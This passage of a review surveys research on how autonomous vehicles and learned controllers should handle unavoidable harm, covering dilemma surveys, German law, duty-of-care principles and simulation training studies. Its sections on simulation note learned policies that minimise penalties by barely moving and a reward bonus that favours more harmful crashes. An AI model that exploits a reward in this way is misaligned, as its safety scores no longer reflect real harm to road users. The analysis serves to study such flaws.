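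Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because the outcome is best overall if every car minimises casualties, yet each buyer is tempted by a car that protects its occupants. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but participants' average support for compulsory sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save ten people. Their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a rule to 21 with it.

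Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring sacrifice could lead to more deaths by delaying the spread of safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country and a sacrifice rule would save one more life a year. Over 20 years the rule would save 20 lives, but delaying the cars by just over a week would cancel that gain. The argument is weakest in assuming that people would act on what they told a survey in 2015 about a product that almost none of them had tried. The researchers warn that these attitudes may not last. Willingness to buy a driverless car also matters less where people hail driverless taxis instead.

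### Forty million choices

The three researchers then worked with others on a much larger survey, a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a driverless car and asked which they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

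The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing the younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older ones. Since one side dies whenever the other lives, even this strong preference means that visitors spared the older side about one time in four.

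Countries fell into three groups. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, showed a weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern group, mostly Latin American countries and countries with French influence, showed stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and fitter people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Visitors from countries with high economic inequality gave more weight to social status. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would have to sell cars with different priorities in East Asia and Latin America.

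Some of these national profiles rest on little data, since the 130 countries analysed had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. The respondents were also volunteers who had come across a website, so they do not represent their countries. To check whether this affected the results, Awad and colleagues compared subgroups of the 492,921 people who reported their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. No preference reversed direction between subgroups, which suggests that a more balanced sample would keep the same broad order. The strength of those preferences could still change, and they compared volunteers only with other volunteers.

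The format also forced visitors who believed that age should make no difference to click on one of the two groups. Their view would appear only as an even split over many dilemmas, so a single answer cannot distinguish someone who wants children to have priority from someone who was forced to pick.

### Decisions at the wheel of a virtual car

Drivers have much less time to reflect than people reading about a dilemma. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, therefore used a virtual-reality headset to put participants at the wheel. The car moved at a constant 36 km/h through fog, which left four seconds to choose between two lanes with people or other hazards in them. The analysis covers 189 participants with an average age of 24.

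When there was one person in one lane and two in the other, 182 of the 189 participants hit the single person. The result was the same with six people in the other lane and nearly the same with four. Most participants also spared younger people rather than older ones. To avoid a group in the road, most drove onto the pavement and hit one person there, and this pattern became consistent once the group had three or more members. The researchers had expected participants to protect people on the pavement, who had taken no part in the traffic.

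In the last set of trials, participants could save a group only by driving off a cliff. Their choices best fitted a model in which people start to sacrifice themselves when the group reaches five. Faulhaber and colleagues add that about half the participants would consistently sacrifice themselves to save only one person, although the smallest group in these trials was two.

The virtual cliff posed no real danger to the driver, which weakens this evidence of self-sacrifice, although it still looks stronger than Bonnefon's surveys. Some participants said afterwards that they had driven into the group to stop the car, expecting injuries rather than deaths because it was moving so slowly. Fifteen others never finished because they felt sick or objected to the experiment, so the people most troubled by hitting someone are probably missing from the results.

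### What a choice between certain outcomes leaves out

Participants in the driving study could press keys to steer left or right but could not brake. A car with the brakes assumed in the earlier pedestrian example (a 0.3-second delay, then 7 m/s²) would stop from 36 km/h in about 10 metres. Participants lost control 15 metres before impact, so such a car could still have stopped at that point. The Moral Machine excluded braking by having the brakes fail. These designs isolate a moral preference, but they cannot show what people would want from a car that can also slow down and so reduce every harm at once.

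These surveys also leave out probability. Bonnefon's participants mostly rejected killing a passenger to save one pedestrian when either choice meant a certain death. If steering into a barrier gave a belted passenger a 2% risk of death, while staying in lane gave the pedestrian a 20% risk, many of the same people might accept steering, because it would remove a large risk by adding a small one. A planner needs to know how much added risk to the passenger is acceptable for a given reduction in the pedestrian's risk, and the survey answer doesn't provide that. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios contained no uncertainty. They ask, without answering, whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider.

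*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, since they may not capture the real situation. The surveys reliably show which principles people endorse when a question forces them to choose, but they are much weaker evidence for the numbers in a harm function.

### Training a policy on moral judgements

Some researchers would rather learn those numbers from people's choices than write them by hand. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for unavoidable collisions, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers commonly use to shape chatbots' answers.

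The researchers first wrote 200 scenarios according to a fixed set of rules. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers that includes the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each possible direction of travel. The policy can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers disabled braking because they intended the component to take over only when braking cannot prevent a collision. The rules also give each scenario a casualty-minimising label, which is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians.

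Next, two raters with no training in ethics looked at pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each trajectory a score *R* that fitted their choices. It used the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the two raters always disagree about one kind of dilemma, the best fit gives the options equal scores, even though neither rater thinks the options are equal.

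The researchers then trained the driving policy for two million steps on 160 of the scenarios, using a reward that weighted the learned score at 0.7 and fixed safety rules at 0.3. On the other 40 scenarios, the policy chose the casualty-minimising action in 17 (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained the policy directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people and that the policy had faithfully learned this preference.

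The data do not support such a specific conclusion. With only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 42.5% runs from about 29% to 58%. That range includes 33%, the expected score of a policy that picks one of the three actions at random. It also includes 50%, which a policy that always swerves left would score on the full set, because left is the correct label in 100 of the 200 scenarios. The 90.3% is not comparable because it is the peak of a training curve, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage.

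The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios. If the test cases had the same mix of labels as the full set, it got all 20 of the "left" cases wrong and 17 of the other 20 correct. Raters who disliked actively redirecting harm would have marked down swerves in both directions, but the policy still swerved right. Unless the scenarios mostly put the option that sacrifices the passengers on the right, a fault in training explains the missing left turns better than a moral preference does. Mbrice and colleagues offer such an explanation in a caption, which attributes the falling performance to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices.

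Another difficulty is that the labels count only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passengers to spare every pedestrian would agree with the casualty-minimising label. The researchers also explain the result partly by a bias towards inaction, but driving a car into a wall to save others is hardly inaction. They do not report how often the raters chose self-sacrifice or how often they agreed with each other. Comparing the policy's choices with the raters' on the same test cases would show whether it had learned their preferences or had failed to learn the task.

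They acknowledge that two raters cannot represent the public. Their success without human feedback is also modest, because the input includes the number of pedestrians in each direction. The right answer is the direction with the smallest of three numbers, which a few lines of ordinary code would find every time. The harder part of an emergency is determining how many people are there and whether the car will hit them, and the experiment supplies both answers in advance.

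### Dilemma judgements in language models

Some driving systems use a language model to interpret unusual scenes, so how these models judge such dilemmas matters. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) presented Moral Machine scenarios to 75 language model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. He calculated the strength of all nine preferences for each configuration, then measured the distance between these values and the human averages.

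Larger models were closer to the human averages. The distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only half of the variation, and models that reason at length before answering did better, particularly the small ones. Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates for the sizes of the commercial models. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, which makes it hard to detect improvements that came from better training rather than size.

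A model scores better on his measure if it shares the preferences of the website's visitors, including those for the young, the fit and people of high status. A model that gave age no weight would be at least 0.49 away from the human averages on that factor alone. Closer agreement with this survey is therefore a poor target for a driving system, particularly in a country that bans decisions based on age.

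*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily training can change such answers. The researchers trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on solutions to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other also learned to weigh what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Both then endorsed saving more lives in driving dilemmas. But the self-interested version, much like Bonnefon's participants, became less willing to buy a car that minimised casualties when family members were on board. The other version gave the same answer whoever was in the car. The original GPT-4o consistently put other people ahead of itself.

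The training games changed the answers about cars even though none of the games involved a car, so a developer could unintentionally alter a model's stated priorities for emergencies. The tests on NVIDIA's driving model showed that what a model writes may not determine how it drives.

### German rules on unavoidable harm

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules for these choices. According to Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine results agree with rule 7, which puts human life ahead of animal life in a dilemma, but conflict with rule 9, which prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. They also read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They predict a strong public backlash the first time a car that ignores age kills children in a dilemma.

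Germany has since put part of this into binding law. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), in the version of November 2023, requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must account for the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

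The ban concerns who the people are and does not mention how many there are, so lawyers and ethicists can still argue about whether a car may hit one person to save five. Faulhaber and colleagues take the strict view that the German constitution's protection of human dignity forbids placing any value on human lives. This would rule out minimising casualties, which their own participants preferred.

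Physical frailty is another unclear case. At the same impact speed, an 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 30-year-old, so a harm function that includes this fact would steer the car towards the younger person. That is the reverse of what most Moral Machine visitors wanted. The prediction depends on age, although the designers could say they were predicting injuries and not valuing lives. Leaving frailty out would avoid the legal doubt but make the harm estimates less accurate.

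A learned policy could break such a ban without anyone having written a rule about age. It could learn to favor children from recorded drivers who swerve harder to avoid them, or from raters who prefer to spare them. Engineers could test for this by replacing a child with an adult in an otherwise identical unavoidable collision and checking whether the trajectory changes. They would also have to match the two figures' size and movement, because the trajectory might change only because a child is smaller or harder to predict. The ban doesn't cover slowing down early near children, since it applies only when danger to life has become unavoidable.

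### The duty of care

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, *Journal of Law and Mobility*, 2022) argues that US law already contains an answer that does not involve comparing victims. Every driver owes every other road user a duty of care, meaning reasonable caution towards them. The paper treats this duty and the traffic code as a social contract, and holds that a car that keeps to the contract has met its ethical obligations even if another action would have caused less total harm.

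They turn this into an order of priority. The car must keep its duty of care to each road user, and it may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no legal manoeuvre would avoid it and following the rule would lead to greater harm. This permission comes from the necessity defence, which excuses defendants who broke the law because they had no reasonable alternative and who avoided more harm than they caused. A Texas appeals court, for example, held that leaving a lane is no offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed.

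Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the car cannot stop in time. Under this order, if the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and then returns to its lane. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. It does this even if hitting the other vehicle would probably do less harm, because the people in that vehicle were not part of the original conflict.

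For engineers, the main advantage is that the car has less to predict. It needs to know whether a manoeuvre would endanger someone who was not already at risk, but not how badly each person would be hurt. Errors in those injury estimates can reverse the choice of a planner that minimises expected harm, as in the earlier example of a shape that could be a person or a bag. The approach also protects the bystander on the pavement, whom most participants in the virtual-reality study were willing to hit.

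A drawback of the principles is that, in Santa Monica, they would have forbidden the car to scrape along the stopped queue to spare the child, however slight the damage, because the people in the queue were not involved. D'Amato and colleagues define harm as a collision of any severity, so a scratched door and a broken leg count equally.

The principles exclude some manoeuvres that would hit nobody. The car must keep a minimum distance from everyone else, called the duty of care envelope, which is larger than the gap needed to avoid contact. If the envelope requires one metre of clearance from an oncoming car, and swerving around the pedestrian would leave only 80 centimetres, the car would have to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious envelope can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, which makes its width one of the most important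 settings in the system.

The principles also don't specify how to choose between people who are already involved, such as two cyclists who fall in front of the car at once. Under the article's approach, the planner uses all available braking and steering to reduce the collision, but designers still need a ranking rule for that case.

Courts give only partial guidance on the details, because traffic law differs between US states, a ruling in one state does not bind the others, and few traffic offences reach an appeals court. The dilemmas omit the driving that leads up to them, but the duty of care covers it. Under California's standard jury instructions, drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians and control their speed.

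### Whether trolley cases mislead engineers

Most of these surveys are based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. D'Amato and colleagues expect such situations to be extremely rare on the road. They add that no system can yet tell individuals apart as finely as the Moral Machine assumes or predict a collision's result several seconds ahead. They also cite Henry Prakken, who studies how to make automated vehicles obey traffic law and doubts that designers need to consider dilemmas at all. He thinks traffic law and ethics rest on the same values of safety and efficiency, so obeying one nearly always satisfies the other.

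The objection is stronger because engineers might treat the puzzle as a design specification. Mbrice and colleagues describe every imminent collision as some form of trolley problem, and they designed a component that chooses a direction but cannot brake. Yet in *Teach-to-Crash*, most of the learned controller's simulated collisions were avoidable, though the study used a generous test of avoidability. In those cases, a component for choosing victims would not have helped and could have caused harm by taking control.

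Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare dilemmas are, because drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They also argue that society should agree on the rules however rare the cases are. That is reasonable, but rarity still matters to a company deciding whether its engineers should work on ranking victims or on earlier braking.

Autonomous cars distribute risk among road users even when no harm is inevitable. Suppose a car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry moves 20 centimetres away from the cyclist. This cuts the chance of hitting the cyclist from 3 to 2 in 10 million and raises the chance of hitting the lorry from 1 to 1.5 in 10 million. Over a billion such passes, the shift prevents 100 collisions with cyclists and causes 50 with lorries. It transfers risk from cyclists to the people in cars and lorries, even though no single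 pass is a dilemma.

This reply shows that designers cannot avoid distributing harm, but not that they can use trolley surveys to decide how, because respondents to those surveys judge deaths that are certain rather than small changes in risk. The duty of care is more relevant because it concerns how much space road users should leave each other and how fast they should travel on every trip. But the traffic code expresses that duty in terms such as "reasonable and prudent", which an engineer has to convert into a distance in centimetres.

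## Simulation studies: training policies to reduce harm in emergencies

Once designers have chosen a harm function, a policy still has to learn to act on it, and ordinary training does little to teach this because emergencies are rare. Suppose a policy trains on a million moments of driving, one of which is an emergency, and its error averages 0.1 in the ordinary moments and is 100 in the emergency. The emergency adds only 0.0001 to the overall average. Handling it perfectly would lower that average by 0.1%, half as much as a 0.2% improvement in ordinary driving would. If the policy cannot improve at both, training that minimises the average will favour ordinary driving.

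Training also proceeds in small batches. With 500 moments in each batch, 1,999 of every 2,000 batches contain no emergency. Making the crash penalty a thousand times larger does not solve this, because those 1,999 batches stay the same and the remaining one causes a very large, sudden change in the policy. Many training programs cap the size of each update, which prevents most of that change but also most of what the policy would learn from the emergency.

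### Practising rare events

Li and Okhrin met this problem when they trained a simulated car, EthicAR, on traffic that Waymo had recorded in six US cities. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), they write that the car's risk cost was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. Their remedy is prioritised experience replay. The training program stores past moments and chooses which ones to learn from again. The chance of choosing moment *i* is

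P*ᵢ* = p*ᵢ*^α / Σ*ⱼ* p*ⱼ*^α

where p*ᵢ* measures how far the outcome differed from what the network had predicted. When α is 0, every moment has the same chance. When α is 1 and the errors are 0.1 and 100, as in the example, the emergency's chance rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. It then turns up in roughly four out of every ten batches of 500.

Replay on its own would teach the policy that emergencies are common. The standard correction multiplies each update by 1/(N × P*ᵢ*)^β, where N is the number of stored moments and β rises to 1 during training. Once β reaches 1, the emergency is replayed a thousand times as often but counts a thousandth as much each time, so its total influence is the same as in ordinary training. The policy still learns better, because many small updates are steadier than one large one. But to make it prioritize emergencies over ordinary driving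 more than it otherwise would, designers have to change the reward or the mix of situations.

*Teach-to-Crash* uses two language models to create crashes on purpose in the CARLA simulator. The smaller model directs two hostile vehicles around the test car, giving each a new position and speed every ten seconds for up to a minute. When collisions stop becoming more frequent or occurring sooner, the larger model suggests a new strategy. On average, 90.8% of the scenes ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, an older method based on a genetic algorithm.

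The scenes are meant for testing, and using them for training would require knowing which crashes the car could have avoided. The framework's test of avoidability is rough, and its results depend heavily on speed. For CARLA's built-in controller, the avoidable share was 39.8% at a target speed of 60 mph and 80.3% at about 48 mph. The lower speed reduces the stopping distance used in the test from about 57 metres to 37. Speed alone cannot explain the change, though, because the avoidable share of PAFOT's crashes stayed at about 31%.

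The test also counts some crashes as avoidable when they probably were not. A crash counts if the road was clear at any moment in the last two seconds, so the test can include a crash with a vehicle that cut in half a second before impact, even though the car had no reason to brake earlier. It can also include a crash in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, where braking would have made things worse. The paper calls the measure "weak evidence" of a flaw that engineers could correct.

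The scenes would also need to be mixed with ordinary traffic, because a policy that met hostile drivers in nine scenes out of ten would probably learn to treat every nearby driver as hostile. The scenes also contain no pedestrians, only two other vehicles on one map of wide, fast roads.

### Penalties and limits on risk

Designers can also vary the penalty depending on what the car hits. Li and Okhrin deduct 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road, and they award 25 for reaching the destination. On these figures alone, the car loses as many points for swerving onto an empty verge as for hitting a pedestrian. The penalties are also the same at any impact speed.

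A separate risk cost accounts for severity. Li and Okhrin adapted it from an earlier planner, which Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 as *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. As Li and Okhrin describe it, the planner scores candidate paths on total risk, risk to the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger and a limit on any one person's risk. Regional guidelines set the weights. The scoring is not learned, so an engineer can see the priorities directly, but somebody has to tune them by hand.

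The planner's harm formula gives each person a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c*ₐ*))

The c terms are constants estimated from data, and Δv is the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, Δv is 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and about 0.5 m/s for the car. Risk is this harm multiplied by the probability of a collision.

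Li and Okhrin keep risk out of the reward and put a limit on it instead. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a cost added. If J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect and D(π) its expected total cost, training looks for

max over π of J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

where η is the limit. The usual method, the Lagrangian, turns the limit into a price λ:

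max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

Suppose the risk limit is 0.01 per trip and the current policy's risk is 0.03. Training then raises λ, which increases the penalty for each unit of risk, until the policy changes. Once the risk falls below the limit, training lowers λ. Designers therefore set the risk limit, and training finds the penalty needed to meet it.

This limit applies to an average, so it too can fail to constrain what a policy does in rare events. If an emergency happens once in a million trips and mishandling it has a cost of 1, it adds at most 0.000001 to D(π). A policy can meet a limit of 0.01 however it handles that emergency. To constrain behavior in emergencies, a limit would have to apply to them separately, and the training data would have to include enough of them to estimate the cost.

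Li and Okhrin's formula for collision probability makes danger look even rarer, because it gives zero unless the car and the other road user overlap at their predicted average positions. Suppose the car expects to pass 10 cm from a pedestrian, and the sideways prediction has a standard deviation of 50 cm. The chance of contact is about 42%, but the formula gives zero. The simulator also predicts where pedestrians and cyclists will go by adding noise to their recorded future paths, which a real car would not have. Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced risk compared with other policies while driving well, but a risk score built on this formula would fail to count many near misses.

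### Three vehicles braking in a line

A simpler setting makes it easier to tell what a policy has learned. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, simulated three vehicles that drive in a line and warn each other by radio. The first meets an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can, and the last does the same after a delay. The learned policy controls only the middle vehicle and sets how hard it brakes. If it brakes too gently, it hits the vehicle ahead, and if it brakes too hard, the vehicle behind hits it.

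In the basic set-up, the outer vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brake at 6 m/s². The middle one travels at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². It reacts after 0.5 seconds and the last vehicle after 0.8. When a rear vehicle runs into a front one at closing speed *v*, the harm to each is

H(front) = *v*² × m(rear) / (m(front) + m(rear))

H(rear) = *v*² × m(front) / (m(front) + m(rear))

where m is mass, so the lighter vehicle suffers more. But the policy minimises the total, and when the two harms are added the masses cancel, leaving *v*². Two impacts at 3 m/s count as 18 and one at 5 m/s counts as 25. A policy that follows this function will accept a bump at each end to prevent one harder crash.

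The training reward adds other terms:

r = w*ₕ* × r(collision) + w*ₚ* × r(risk) + w*ⱼ* × r(jerk) + r(terminal)

The collision term is a penalty proportional to *v*². The risk term penalises short gaps and short times to collision, and the jerk term penalises abrupt changes in braking. The terminal term is a bonus for finishing without a collision. This bonus can make training favour a policy that does not minimise harm. Suppose the bonus offsets 20 units of harm, and the policy can either crash with a harm of 10 in every scene or avoid contact in half the scenes and cause a harm of 30 in the rest. The second option does more harm on average (15 against 10) but gets more reward, because the bonus adds an average of 10 per scene.

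Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with an analytical baseline, a set of formulas that finds the single constant deceleration with the least total harm. Their hybrid rule chooses between them. When the warning arrives, the vehicle calculates the harm predicted for the baseline, simulates the whole manoeuvre under the learned policy, and follows the learned policy only if its predicted harm is no greater.

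To test whether this protects against a poor policy, they stopped one training run before it converged and ran 5,000 simulated emergencies. The last column below is average harm divided by the share of simulations that ended in a crash.

| Method | Runs with a crash | Average harm per run | Average harm per crashed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical baseline | 85.3% | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Unconverged learned policy | 74.7% | 12.2 | 16.4 |
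| Hybrid | 59.9% | 7.4 | 12.3 |

The learned policy crashed less often than the baseline but did more harm, because its crashes were worse. It would have ranked higher if only crashes were counted. The hybrid did better than either because the two methods failed in different scenes. For example, suppose the baseline caused 10 units of harm in every scene, while the policy caused none in half the scenes and 24 in the other half. Their averages would be 10 and 12, but using the less harmful method in each scene would lower the average to 5.

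The hybrids did even better with fully trained policies. Over 10,000 random scenes, braking as hard as possible led to a crash in 93.9% of cases and an average harm of 33.6. The baseline crashed in 85.2% of cases, with an average harm of 9.9. Hybrids built on the training algorithms SAC and PPO crashed in 59.0% and 59.7% of cases, with average harms of 5.7 and 5.6, respectively.

Most of the remaining crashes were probably unavoidable. The first vehicle needs v₁²/12 metres to stop, and the last needs 0.8v₃ + v₃²/12, including its delay. If the last vehicle would come to rest beyond the point where the first one stops, the middle vehicle cannot prevent a collision. When both outer vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the combined gap between them must be at least 16 metres. In the random scenes, each of the two gaps was between 5 and 10 metres and the speeds were between 18 and 22 m/s. If all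 these values were equally likely, about 56% of the scenes were inevitable collision states. On that estimate, the hybrids avoided nearly every avoidable crash, and about a third of the baseline's crashes were avoidable.

### The same reward, different manoeuvres

SAC and PPO trained on the same reward but did not always learn the same behaviour. In one scene, the first vehicle was travelling at 22 m/s, and the middle vehicle started 5 metres behind it and 9 metres ahead of the last. The PPO policy accelerated briefly and then braked as hard as it could, which kept the middle vehicle further from the one behind. The SAC policy braked for most of the manoeuvre and kept the middle vehicle further from the one ahead. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

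One likely reason is that the scene had many good solutions. Given the stopping distances above, the last vehicle would stop 5 metres short of the first, so the middle one could stop anywhere in that space. All of these stops avoid the collision penalty and earn the full bonus, so their rewards differ only in the smaller terms for risk and jerk.

The risk term may even favour the two ends of the space over the middle, because it penalises each gap through an S-shaped curve that flattens when the gap is very short. For example, with a target gap of 5 metres and a steepness of 1 per metre (values chosen here for illustration), two gaps of 2.5 metres give a total penalty of 1.85, while gaps of 0.5 and 4.5 metres give only 1.61, whichever vehicle gets the shorter one. A policy that happens to start learning near one end would have to pass through worse results to reach the other.

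The algorithms also search differently. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions during training and learns repeatedly from stored experience. PPO learns from its current behaviour and limits how much each update can change that behaviour. Either difference could push a policy towards one end. The people in whichever vehicle gets the short gap are more likely to be hit if somebody brakes less well than expected, and an inspector could not tell from the reward alone which vehicle that would be.

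The study simplifies the problem in several ways. None of the vehicles steer, and the outer two always brake at full force. The middle vehicle has exact values for their speeds, distances, delays and braking capacities, and it reaches any deceleration it chooses instantly. It can also accelerate at 7 m/s², which would take it from rest to 100 km/h in four seconds, although it weighs 5.5 tonnes. PPO's manoeuvre in this scene begins with acceleration. The starting gaps, a quarter to half a second at 20 m/s, are far shorter than careful drivers leave. Harm depends only on speed and mass, not on how many people a vehicle carries.

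### Fewer collisions or gentler ones

The unconverged braking policy had fewer but harder crashes than the baseline, and the same trade-off appears in city driving. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained cars in the CARLA simulator using rewards from models that interpret images. One model scores how closely a bird's-eye view of the scene matches a sentence about a clear road rather than one about a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, a larger model looks at three successive frames and describes the danger. The finished policy drives without these models because a large one can take half a second to two seconds per answer, which is too slow to control a car.

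In one experiment, the researchers removed every collision penalty to test whether the picture-based rewards were enough on their own. On the test routes, their earlier method, VLM-RL, had the fewest collisions, 0.13 per trip, at an average speed of 4.6 km/h. DriveVLM-RL had more collisions, 0.20 per trip, but at an average speed of 0.7 km/h. If harm grows with the square of speed, as in the braking study, VLM-RL caused nearly 30 times as much harm per trip as DriveVLM-RL.

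That ratio is very uncertain because, over ten routes and three training runs, it comes from about four collisions for VLM-RL and six for DriveVLM-RL. None of these average speeds was above walking pace either, although the gap was wider when training included collision penalties (10.1 km/h against 1.75). The 1.75 average has a standard deviation of 3.02 over the three training runs. Since speeds cannot be negative, two runs must have averaged almost zero and the third about 5.2 km/h.

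The gentler impacts do not seem to come from slower driving in general, because both policies averaged about 14.5 km/h in that comparison. Huang and colleagues conclude that DriveVLM-RL was braking before contact. But if the measure is the car's own speed, a stationary car hit by another at 40 km/h would count as a collision at 0 km/h. Closing speed, which the braking study used, would distinguish that crash from a gentle impact.

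Some of the comparison policies avoided collisions by hardly moving, so a low collision count means little unless the car also completes its trips. One policy had no collisions on the test routes but averaged only 0.08 km/h. Another, trained with a penalty of 1 for each collision and no other reward, averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination. Kraus and colleagues warned that minimising penalties teaches a car to stay where it is.

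When trained without a penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, DriveVLM-RL hit them an average of 476 times, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for a policy rewarded mainly for smooth driving. The picture-based rewards helped, but they were a weak substitute for the penalty.

In four towns not used in training, DriveVLM-RL completed 5.8% of its trips, compared with 14.3% for the smooth-driving policy. Its average collision speed was 4.9 km/h, less than half that of either other policy. It seems to have retained its ability to reduce collision severity in new towns better than its ability to complete trips.

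### Learned load shedding

Relays that shed load on a power grid usually follow fixed rules about which customers to cut off, and these rules can fail. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) gives an example from a simulated grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Two attacks disturbed the grid from the same starting conditions, and the response to each was to cut off bus 6. The grid became stable again after one attack, but the disturbance grew after the other.

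Learned controllers try to choose power cuts that suit the disturbance. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) describes an early one, tested on a simulated grid with 39 buses. Its reward contains a barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the voltage approaches a safety limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021) explains that training keeps the policies with the highest rewards, so it should never settle on one that crosses the limit.

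A barrier cannot rank the options when none of them is safe. If every cut leaves the voltage outside the limit, every cut scores minus infinity, whether the voltage ends up slightly too low or collapses. To choose between them, the controller needs a finite penalty that grows with the size of the violation, like the graded penalties for cars.

The weights determine how much supply customers lose. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026), raising the penalty on load shedding led the learned controllers to cut off less load. The learned methods cost more to run than a conventional optimiser because they stored energy for outages that might never come. Whether the extra cost is justified depends on how often outages happen.

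Researchers have also tried constrained training on voltage regulation, which is related to load shedding but is part of a grid's everyday operation. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) found that training on reward alone did not reliably keep voltages within their limits. A policy trained with an adaptive Lagrangian, and with corrections from people who had rejected its unsafe actions, had no violations in the tests. The task is harder when several controllers share a grid. In one task in *PowerZooJax* (September 2026), a set of benchmarks, six controllers act on local equipment but have to keep voltages within limits across the whole grid. The task measures violations by the number of buses outside the limits, so a bus slightly below its limit counts as much as one whose voltage has collapsed.

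### What simulation cannot establish

According to *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), the use of learned controllers in grid control rooms "remains virtually non-existent", partly because operators cannot let a policy learn by trial and error on equipment that people depend on. Training in simulation avoids that danger, but the results then depend on how well the simulator matches the real system.

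Running more simulations does not make the simulator match real roads any better. If a policy handled 5,000 independent simulated emergencies without a failure, its true failure rate would be below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence, but only for emergencies drawn in the same way from the same simulator. Five million runs without a failure would lower that limit a thousandfold but would provide no information about types of emergency that the simulator leaves out. The runs also can't be used to estimate how often each type happens on real roads, because the simulator's designers set those frequencies.

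The driving studies also mostly leave out perception. The braking policy receives exact measurements, EthicAR receives accurate positions for nearby road users, and DriveVLM-RL receives a map that CARLA draws from its own record of where everything is. These tests therefore don't show how the policies would respond if a pedestrian in a camera image was misclassified as a shadow. They also can't show whether the harm scores match real injuries, because the simulated vehicles have no people in them.

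Small errors in the physics can turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash. In the scene where SAC and PPO behaved differently, the middle vehicle had 5 metres to stop in. If the last vehicle reacted after 1 second instead of 0.8, it would travel 4 metres further. If its tyres also gave 5.5 m/s² of braking instead of 6, it would need another 3 metres, more than the space left. The hybrid rule would not protect against these errors, because it would calculate the harm of both manoeuvres from the same wrong figures.

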